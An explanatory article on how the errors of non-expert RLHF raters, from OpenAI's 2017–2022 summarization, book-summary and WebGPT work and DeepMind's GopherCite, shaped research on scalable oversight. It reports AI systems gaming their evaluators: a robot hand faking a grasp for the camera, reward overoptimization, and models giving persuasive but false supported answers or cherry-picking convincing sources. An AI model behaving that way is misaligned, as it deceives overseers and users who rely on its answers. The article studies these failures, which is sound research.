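# How the failures of non-expert raters shaped research on scalable oversight

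## What raters do, and the different reasons they get things wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Raters, whom papers also call labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or contractors, are paid to compare or score the model's outputs. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories used RLHF to turn language models into summarizers and assistants, often with raters who could not check the facts, code or long documents they were given. These raters' failures influenced research on scalable oversight, which seeks reliable ways to supervise a model on tasks that its supervisors cannot easily judge unaided.

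How much researchers can learn about supervision from a rater's mistake depends on why the rater made it. If the rater misread the instructions, the instructions need to be better. But some raters understand the instructions, take their time and still can't tell a good answer from a bad one. They need a different kind of help, and replacing them with other raters may not improve the results.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

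*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and training the main model to score well on the reward model. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and a language model writes two answers for a rater to compare. Answer A warns in two short sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the tablets, and recommends asking a pharmacist. Answer B claims in a confident paragraph that the combination is safe because the drugs act on different parts of the body. The rater picks B, although A is right.

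The laboratory then trains the reward model, a learned predictor of human ratings that gives every answer a numerical score. Most versions convert scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(rater chooses B) = exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

When both scores are 0, the predicted probability that the rater chooses B is 0.5. Because the rater chose B, training pushes b up and a down. The predicted probability of that choice is 0.73 when b is 1 and a is 0, and 0.88 when b is 2 and a is 0. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, which falls from 0.69 to 0.31 to 0.13 across the three cases. The formula does not take into account whether either answer is correct about ibuprofen.

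A single comparison changes the reward model only slightly, but over thousands of them it learns whichever features of an answer predict the raters' choices, and it can then score answers that no rater has seen. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method works for video games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

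Random errors do limited damage. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. If 80% of attentive raters would prefer answer A, this lowers A's share to 77%, and A still wins. But more data reinforces a systematic error. If most raters prefer a confident explanation to an accurate one when the two conflict, the reward model that best predicts their choices will score confidence above accuracy, and optimization will produce more confident explanations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which people favored assertive answers over factual ones, since facts are hard to judge without outside help.

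An early example comes from robotics. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object and was trained to get human evaluators' approval. It learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a successful grasp on screen, and the evaluators approved.

Models can also go wrong when the ratings contain no mistakes, which makes it harder to blame the raters. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that a reward model fitted to limited feedback assigns wrong scores to outputs unlike those it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in Pong, using comparisons supplied by a program with access to the game's true score. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played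 endless volleys.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the same kind of failure with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rises with the square root of the distance between the trained model and its starting point, then declines as training continues. Since a bad final model can result from either rater error or overoptimization, showing that raters erred requires looking at the ratings themselves.

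### Five causes of rater error

The wrong choice about ibuprofen could have come about in at least five ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | How it could lead a rater to answer B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding what the researchers want | The rater takes "helpful" to mean reassuring and complete | Clearer instructions, worked examples, feedback on early ratings |
| Low effort or weak incentives | The rater earns a fixed sum per comparison and picks the longer answer unread | Better pay schemes, consistency checks, selection |
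| Too little time or no access to sources | The rater has thirty seconds and no way to look up the drug | More time, search tools, a fuller view of the output |
| Missing expertise | The rater opens a drug reference and cannot follow it | Raters trained in the subject |
| Limits shared by all humans | The explanation is persuasive enough to mislead a pharmacist too | Assistance in judging, for instance from another model |

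Raters can easily misunderstand a task. The contractors in the 2017 experiments had task descriptions of only one or two sentences. The wording of instructions can also help. For a simulated robot called Ant, the researchers asked raters to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and the agent trained on those ratings did significantly better than one trained on comparisons computed from the task's true reward. Language tasks leave more room for misreading. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

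Some raters put in little effort, partly because of how they are paid. Casper and colleagues observe that laboratories often pay per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that some knowledge workers now pass their work to chatbots. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who either considers a comparison carefully or flips a coin. Coin-flippers are hard to catch because preference data usually has no answer key, and a conscientious rater may legitimately disagree with the expert who checks the work. The paper therefore proposes measuring raters against their own earlier answers and tying bonuses to the result. In the model, someone who flips coins will repeat a choice half the time, while a careful rater who favors one answer with 90% probability will repeat it 82% of the time. However, a rater who always picks the longer answer will also pass this check.

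Raters had little time from the beginning. In 2017, contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison of clips lasting one or two seconds. An agent trained on their feedback never got past the first level of the game Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that such short clips were confusing to judge. Evaluators also misjudged the robot hand because they could not see depth from a single camera. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

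Extra time or a better camera angle doesn't help a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed security vulnerabilities that AI code assistants had introduced. A security specialist might have caught them, but no specialist exists for some other outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the delayed effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. All humans also have psychological biases, such as being swayed by the order in which options appear. These can be less serious than they sound, since shuffling the order is easy and keeps the bias from consistently favoring one answer.

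Misunderstanding, low effort and lack of time or sources are contractor-specific problems, which better instructions, selection, pay, time or feedback would remove. Missing expertise and universal human limits are capability gaps, in which even a careful, well-managed rater lacks the knowledge or skill to judge the output. Missing expertise fits this second group less neatly, because a laboratory can solve it by hiring someone who knows the answer, as long as such a person exists.

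Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between "tractable" problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They count mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable and the evaluation of difficult tasks as fundamental, but concede that the boundary is not sharp. One reason is that errors raters could avoid with more time can persist because nobody will pay for that time. The 2017 team reported that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human labor. At ten minutes each, they would take more than 800 hours.

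### Why a wrong label does not reveal its cause

All five raters in the table preferred B, so their ratings look the same in the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among common errors in rating data and gives three remedies: fact-checking, expert labels, and grounding answers in retrieved documents. Which remedy is worth paying for depends on why the rater made the error. If the rater only needed to look something up, a search engine costs less than a pharmacist, but it won't help a rater who never read the answers.

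Counting suspect labels does not help much to explain raters' errors either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of the 321,600 human comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, an estimated noise rate of 39%. Some of the flagged labels are probably honest disagreements rather than mistakes, and the estimate does not show how many of the rest came from haste, ignorance or misread instructions.

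Even when researchers have ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the raters, they may not be able to tell why raters get things wrong. Christiano and colleagues had the true scores for Atari games, and found that human comparisons often worked about as well as 40% fewer comparisons computed from those scores. They suggested human error, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labeling as possible reasons, but couldn't say how much each contributed.

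Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking raters' consistency by repeating questions, rewording them, and changing the order of the options. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters from existing rating data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed in 18.6% of cases, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters' errors evidently leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. These were judgments of harm, however, and it would be rash to assume the figures apply to factual questions. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, the tests miss raters who consistently misread "helpful". They would also miss a rater who knows nothing about drug interactions and finds answer B convincing every time.

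Researchers can learn more about why a rater made an error by changing the conditions the rater works under. The white lines in OpenAI's robot scene let evaluators see depth, and the trick stopped working. This suggests that the camera view had caused their errors, not a lack of competence. For the ibuprofen question, a laboratory could explain the criterion again, then allow the rater an hour and a search engine, then bring in a pharmacist. If the error persisted through all three steps, that would be good evidence of a limit that humans share. Few early language-model projects ran such a sequence, so readers usually have to infer the cause of an error from the conditions the projects happened to vary.

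### Scalable oversight before the language-model ratings

The theory that these failures later supported is older than most of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave scalable oversight its name, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would maximize how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours. Nobody can inspect every training example for hours, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass those by hiding the mess. The paper suggested combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones and learning when the quick ones are trustworthy. This version of the problem assumes that a person with enough time would judge correctly.

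Later definitions drop that premise. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asks how to give feedback on tasks that humans find hard to evaluate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) goes further and describes systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what humans must evaluate. A hurried contractor who approves a false answer is therefore a clear example of the 2016 problem, but rather weak evidence about the one Bowman and colleagues describe.

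The change of emphasis was already visible in 2018, when three proposals appeared within seven months. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue for competing answers before a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by delegating easier subquestions to copies of the current model. The model then trains on the combined result. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which models trained on simpler tasks help a user evaluate the next model's work on a harder one.

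The stated motive for these proposals was the difficulty of judging some problems, not careless or badly briefed contractors. The amplification paper was aimed at problems "beyond human scale", such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network, and the debate paper at flaws too subtle for a person to detect. The experiments used much simpler tasks. Debate was tested on images of handwritten digits with a classifier as the judge, and amplification on five algorithmic puzzles with a hand-coded program in the human's role. But the theory was still informed by experience with real raters, since Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both papers, had also worked on the 2017 experiments with contractors.

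Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and their proposal depends on this. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but expected evaluation to be easier if the user also asks for an explanation. The ibuprofen question shows how that could go wrong, because the explanation in answer B persuaded the rater. In 2018, whether people can evaluate what a capable model writes was an open empirical question. The ratings that laboratories collected for language models from 2019 onward provided evidence on this question and many of the tasks on which researchers would later test the three proposals.

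## Summaries that pleased contractors but not researchers, 2019–2020

One of OpenAI's first attempts to train a language model on raters' choices produced a model that the raters liked but the researchers did not. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, picked the best of four outputs at a time, since someone who has read a long text can compare several summaries of it with little extra effort.

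After 5,000 comparisons on the style tasks, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The summarization model was trained on 60,000 labels and mostly copied. In its summaries of Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences came word for word from the post, and for news articles 98% did. It copied selectively, reusing the opening words of 28% of Reddit posts but only 0.2% of those that began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so".

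Raters preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries in the datasets 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. An even cruder method, "lead-3", which takes the first three sentences of the text, was preferred to the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers disagreed with the raters about the reference summaries and found them accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

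### Why copying appealed

The instructions told raters to mark down a summary that included information missing from the source or, for news, quotations that did not appear verbatim in the article. The instructions did not discourage copying, and a sentence copied whole from an article is usually still true in the summary. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each of four models and found that the model that copied most was also by far the most accurate.

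| Model | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then on ratings | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |
| Trained on ratings alone | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |

The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. A careful rater who put accuracy first would therefore have had good reason to choose copied text. The original model sometimes copied, and because it was accurate when it did, the ratings reinforced this behavior.

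Raters also chose copies over the human references, which accuracy alone can't explain if the references were accurate too. OpenAI attributed this to speed. Checking that a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than working out whether a paraphrase is faithful, so raters could save time with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". In the paper itself, Ziegler and colleagues suggested more cautiously that some raters may have done this.

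Scale AI had a system for catching careless raters. It taught the task to a few trusted people and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these test questions with the real ones and removed freelancers who did poorly on them. However, all the test questions used outputs from the original GPT-2. As training went on, the real questions came from a model that copied more and more, and the test questions no longer resembled them. The researchers were also collecting labels while the model trained, and typically needed each one back within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices could already have been used to train the reward model.

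The raters had no quick way to warn the researchers either. During one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the text stayed fluent. Raters followed their instructions and rejected sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving raters something like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

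### A mix-up in the agreement figures

Measuring how often raters and researchers choose the same output (their agreement rate) is a natural way to detect a mismatch between them. During data collection, five different raters answered each question in a 5% subset. The team later sampled 100 of these questions, and two of the paper's authors answered each one.

Ziegler and colleagues write in the main text that authors and raters agreed 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries. In their appendix table, these are the agreement rates between pairs of raters. The table lists author-rater agreement as 44% on cheerfulness and 38% on summaries, and agreement between two authors as 62% and 61%. The table is probably right, because it gives the 38% and 46% a margin of ±2 points, against ±5 for the rows involving authors, as one would expect if those two figures came from the much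 larger number of rater pairs.

The corrected figures suggest different problems in the two tasks. For cheerfulness, author–rater agreement falls between the other two rates, as it should if everyone was looking for the same thing and the raters were just less reliable at it. For summaries, the raters agreed with each other more often than with the authors, as they would if they shared a standard that the authors didn't hold, such as a liking for copied text. This is only weak evidence, since the eight-point gap is not large relative to the margins of error. The sample also contained only outputs from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied whole sentences, so the figures don't measure agreement on the summaries that caused the dispute.

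### The repair

Much of the same team tried again a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They used larger models and trained only on Reddit posts, but they also changed almost everything about how they worked with raters. They wrote the instructions only after comparing many summaries themselves and discussing disagreements with a small group of raters. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they then hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the direct financial reason to rush.

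New raters went through paid training, where for some comparisons they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, raters had to write down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with researchers on video calls. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, so the team could compare raters, show them where they differed and dismiss the weakest. The researchers also stopped collecting labels while the model was training and instead sent raters large batches of comparisons, which left more time for checking.

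On a subset of comparisons, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that raters and researchers would agree 73% of the time across the whole training set.

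Some of the remaining disagreement was reasonable. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries about breaking down while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and about organizing her bridesmaids. One summary covers both worries but wrongly claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only that she might cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. Researchers also had trouble agreeing, but their agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from oversights or unsettled criteria that discussion could fix. But people who confer no longer judge independently, and they can talk each other into a wrong answer.

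### Correcting for chance

The 2019 and 2020 figures are not directly comparable, because two people guessing at random will agree 25% of the time when they choose among four options and 50% of the time when they choose between two. A common correction measures how far agreement gets from chance toward perfection:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options, 38% agreement is about 17% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, or (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75. With two options, 77% agreement is 54% of the way, or (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50.

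| Who agreed on Reddit summaries | Options | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of raters, Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| Authors and raters, Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| Pairs of authors, Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | 61% | 48% |
| Researchers and raters, Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| Pairs of researchers, Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 73% | 46% |
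| Researchers after discussion, Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 95% | 90% |

The rise from 17% to 54% is a rough comparison and may not mean that agreement tripled, because the formula treats every disagreement among four options as equally serious, even if two people narrowed the field to the same two candidates. Suppose both can tell that summaries A and B are better than C and D, but choose at random within each pair. If they pick the best of four, they will agree half the time, which the formula corrects to 33%. If they judge the six possible pairs one by one, they will agree on all four pairs that mix a good summary with a bad one and, on average, on one of the other two. Their agreement is then 83%, or 67% after correction, which makes the same two people look twice as reliable.

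Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. People often agree on these only by chance, so dropping them probably raised the agreement rate. In 2019, raters had to choose one output even when the outputs were nearly identical.

The format of the question affects both raters and researchers, so it is safer to compare them within each project. In 2019, raters' agreement with researchers on summaries exceeded chance by only about a third as much as researchers' agreement with each other. In 2020, raters agreed with researchers at least as well as researchers agreed with each other. Agreement between researchers, corrected for chance, was nearly the same in both projects (48% and 46%), so it seems unlikely that raters improved only because the choices had become easier.

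### How much of the failure was contractor-specific?

On Reddit posts, most of the disagreement between raters and researchers probably came from how the raters were trained and managed. They could read each post in full, and judging a summary of it took no special knowledge. Once the team trained and managed its raters differently, they matched the researchers, even though Scale AI still supplied some of them. The raters also seem to have stopped favoring copying more than the researchers did. On pairs of summaries from one of the models that had not been trained on ratings, always picking the summary that copied more would have matched the raters' choices 58% of the time and the researchers' choices 62% of the time. Simple copying methods scored poorly on Reddit in 2020, whereas in 2019 one such method, lead-3, had beaten the human references 97% of the time.

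It is much harder to tell which change solved the problem, because the team made them all at once. The new instructions, for instance, listed six qualities of a good summary and put capturing the "essence" of the post first. That alone might have ended the preference for copied text among conscientious raters. The drop in the model's copying isn't clean evidence of better ratings either, because all the rating-trained models of 2020 started from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries. The 2019 model with that starting point copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit, with the old raters. The reference summaries also changed, because the 2020 team filtered out very short ones, which were usually poor.

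The 2019 raters' judgments of news summaries were more reasonable than the researchers first thought. The retrained raters of 2020 still preferred lead-3 summaries, scoring them 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries. Lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer, but Stiennon and colleagues estimated that they would score 5.68 even at the same length. Suspecting an error, the researchers checked 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which a rater had scored lead-3 at least three points higher. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article.

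The explanation was that these references were originally "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable and that it was a mistake to treat the highlights as examples of good summaries. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) similarly called reference summaries "usually noisy". The raters' 84% preference for copied news summaries in 2019 therefore overstates how often they were wrong. Some of them may have been lazy and still reached a defensible answer.

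Fixing the problem also took thousands of hours of raters' time, and a great deal of the researchers' own, to collect about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of short posts. A laboratory that wants ratings on many different tasks may be unwilling to give each one this much attention.

### Screening raters by agreement

OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow users' instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They aimed for at least 75% agreement on both tests, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. These cutoffs were soft,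 and the final selection was subjective, partly because the researchers also considered which groups' sensitivities candidates felt able to recognize. Such screening became common enough that *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists it as a way to get good feedback, along with using "super raters" chosen for their high agreement.

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test and provided no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. A high agreement rate is therefore no proof of careful selection. Screening may still have been useful, since its main purpose was to find people who were good at recognizing sensitive content. The two groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the individual preferences of the raters who trained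 it.

### What agreement with researchers leaves out

Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", so a rater was right when they agreed with the researchers. But researchers can be mistaken too, as they were about the news references, and they discovered that mistake only by going back and reading the raters' explanations.

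InstructGPT has a clearer example, in which the instructions to raters may have caused the problem. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as size, weight and distance. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such answers arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. Raters who followed that instruction would have agreed with the researchers and still taught the model to hedge. The instructions for the training data also ranked helpfulness above truthfulness, so a rater could follow them correctly while knowingly preferring a less truthful answer. The final evaluations reversed the order.

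Raters can agree closely with one another and still be wrong. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) gave 200 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk two rounds of tests on evaluating summaries. Only 12 passed both, at a cost of about $43 for each person found. In the second round, the best-matched pair of workers reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55, where 1 is perfect, while three language researchers reached 0.27 on the same task. Yet on a subset of the data, the team found that the selected workers matched expert judgments less well than expected, and concluded that they needed further training in correctness. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether ratings measure the intended quality before deciding how to combine them.

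Combining ratings cancels out random mistakes, but not shared ones. In the 2020 project, taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But the 2019 evaluations also used majority votes of three, and lead-3 still won them easily. Removing the raters who agreed least with the others did not improve the 2020 reward model, which suggests that their unusual choices still contained useful information.

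Agreement rates also depend on which outputs people compare. The 77% came from summaries by a small model that had not yet been trained on ratings, because the researchers had labeled those the most. On summaries from the larger, fully trained model, raters agreed with each other only about 60% of the time (±6 points), or 21% after correcting for chance. Two good summaries are harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones, so the measure becomes less informative as the model improves.

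All these checks assume that the researchers can judge the work. Stiennon and colleagues noted that anyone can spot an inaccurate news summary by reading the article, but said they were more interested in tasks that people can't easily evaluate. OpenAI soon moved on to summaries of whole books, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the 2020 project as a starting point when she proposed experiments with models more able than their supervisors. For InstructGPT, raters were generally supposed to skip questions they lacked the expertise to answer. This was sensible for training, but it means the project's agreement rates reveal little about questions beyond the raters' knowledge.

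Ziegler and colleagues had already suggested asking raters for something other than an overall choice, such as a description of what is wrong with a summary or a proposed correction. Two people may disagree about which flaw is most serious but still each accept that the other has found a real one, and a third person can check a specific flaw against the text.

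## Book summaries and web answers that raters could not check, 2021–2022

The raters in OpenAI's 2020 project could read a whole Reddit post before judging a summary of it, but this became impractical when OpenAI moved on to novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues report in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) that contractors took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarize it. The labor needed for 100,000 ratings and sample summaries of short texts would have covered at most 2,000 books. The researchers needed a way for raters to judge book summaries without reading the books.

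Carelessness is a less likely explanation for this project's problems than for those in 2019. The team rehired many of the raters from 2020, again paid them by the hour, and often had a second rater give detailed feedback on the first one's work.

### Judging a book in pieces

A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in order, 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarizes each group. This leaves about 20 longer summaries, which the model combines in groups of up to eight, and so on until one summary of at most 384 tokens covers the whole book. To help the model follow the story, the program also gives it summaries of earlier parts of the book. The method is a simple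 form of iterated amplification, one of the three 2018 proposals, with a fixed rule for dividing the work.

At each level, raters compared two summaries of the model's input, which was either a passage from the book or a string of shorter summaries. For a passage, Wu and colleagues estimated that reading took two and a half minutes and each comparison took one and a half. Raters usually compared three pairs of summaries for the same passage, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison, including reading.

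To evaluate the finished summaries, the researchers had to pay people to read the full books. They chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently to be in GPT-3's training data. Two raters read each book, each wrote their own summary, and they scored the models' summaries and each other's on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

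The two readers of each book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summary was better. Raters and researchers agreed about as often on Reddit posts in 2020, which suggests that people can judge book summaries if someone pays for their time. The comparison is loose because the book summaries came from models of very different quality, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

### Errors that the pieces hide

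Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A rater who saw only the passage could easily have accepted this. At the next level, a summary that repeated the mistake would have counted as accurate, because raters were told to compare each summary with the text the model had summarized, not with the book.

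Other errors show up only across multiple passages. A clue in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in a summary of its chapter. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Raters who had read the books complained most often that the model confused characters, and it sometimes even gave the protagonist the author's name.

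Some of these errors came from how the team set up the task. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to consult the original text when a summary was confusing, but their models could not process enough text at once, and the change would have complicated both the software and the raters' work. Checking the original would probably have revealed the marriage proposal, but it would have helped less with the slow build-up of resentment, which a rater can recognize only by reading much of the book.

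Raters also agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so the ratings became less reliable at higher levels of summarization. This may be one reason training on all levels of the book worked no better than training on the opening section alone. The researchers could not fully explain that result and did not rule out a bug.

### Asking whether the sources support the answer

A rater who compares two answers to a factual question may need evidence from anywhere on the internet. OpenAI and DeepMind both tried to spare raters this search by making the model supply the evidence. For the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, a rater would have seen quotations from web pages next to each answer and judged whether they supported it, which is easier than finding out whether the answer is true.

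In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five using a simple text browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links and copy passages to use as references. OpenAI did not require raters to do their own research, which it considered difficult and subjective. Raters judged how trustworthy the sources were and how well they supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Raters then chose the more useful answer overall, giving the most weight to whether it contained unsupported information.

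OpenAI collected 21,500 comparisons, which took about ten minutes each on average, or some 3,600 hours in total. For most of the project, though, raters had to complete the full procedure only 10% of the time. Otherwise they could skip everything except the final choice, the only part used in training. Many of the choices may therefore have involved less claim-by-claim checking than the full procedure required.

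Raters preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers that contractors wrote using the same browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted Reddit answers. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references, hired new raters and told them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. The researchers considered this comparison less meaningful, partly because judging accuracy without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

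DeepMind narrowed the rater's job further with GopherCite, a model that gives a short answer and one quotation from a page found through Google (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Software can force the quotation to match the page word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They were told to reject answers they already knew were false, but also not to use Google and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct.

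The raters who supplied the training data had passed a test of how often they agreed with the researchers. In the first round, the threshold was 85% agreement, and only 24 of 100 candidates met it.

On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters judged 80% of the answers from the best version of GopherCite to be both plausible and supported. The dataset's own answers, with the Wikipedia passages its annotators had chosen, met that standard 83.5% of the time, so GopherCite was close to the practical ceiling. On 121 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, it scored 67%. When it declined to answer the 30% of questions on which the reward model scored it lowest, its scores on the rest were about 90% and 80%.

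### Sources that persuade

A supported answer can still be false, and Menick and colleagues measured how often this happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. The researchers then had the same answers judged without the quotations but with the dataset's list of correct and incorrect answers, and 22.4% counted as truthful. At least 36.9% of all the answers were therefore plausible and supported but untrue, which is more than 60% of those rated plausible and supported. The share would probably be much lower on ordinary questions, which are less misleading.

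The model answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted text about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true. They had followed the rules as they understood them, and the instructions and training examples had not covered slogans or fiction.

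Clearer instructions would not entirely solve this problem. It is much easier to find a page that connects Red Bull with wings than one stating that the drink does not make people grow them, so requiring a model to always quote something favors the false answer.

WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Its raters were told to consider how reliable the sources were, which may have helped, but the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure. WebGPT still made the same kind of mistake. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and quoted an unreliable source.

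A more serious weakness is that a model can choose reliable sources selectively. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their method rewards models that "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question. In one test, they asked it about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions in skeptical, neutral and affirming terms. Questions that took the false belief for granted, such as how old Mozart was when he composed "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

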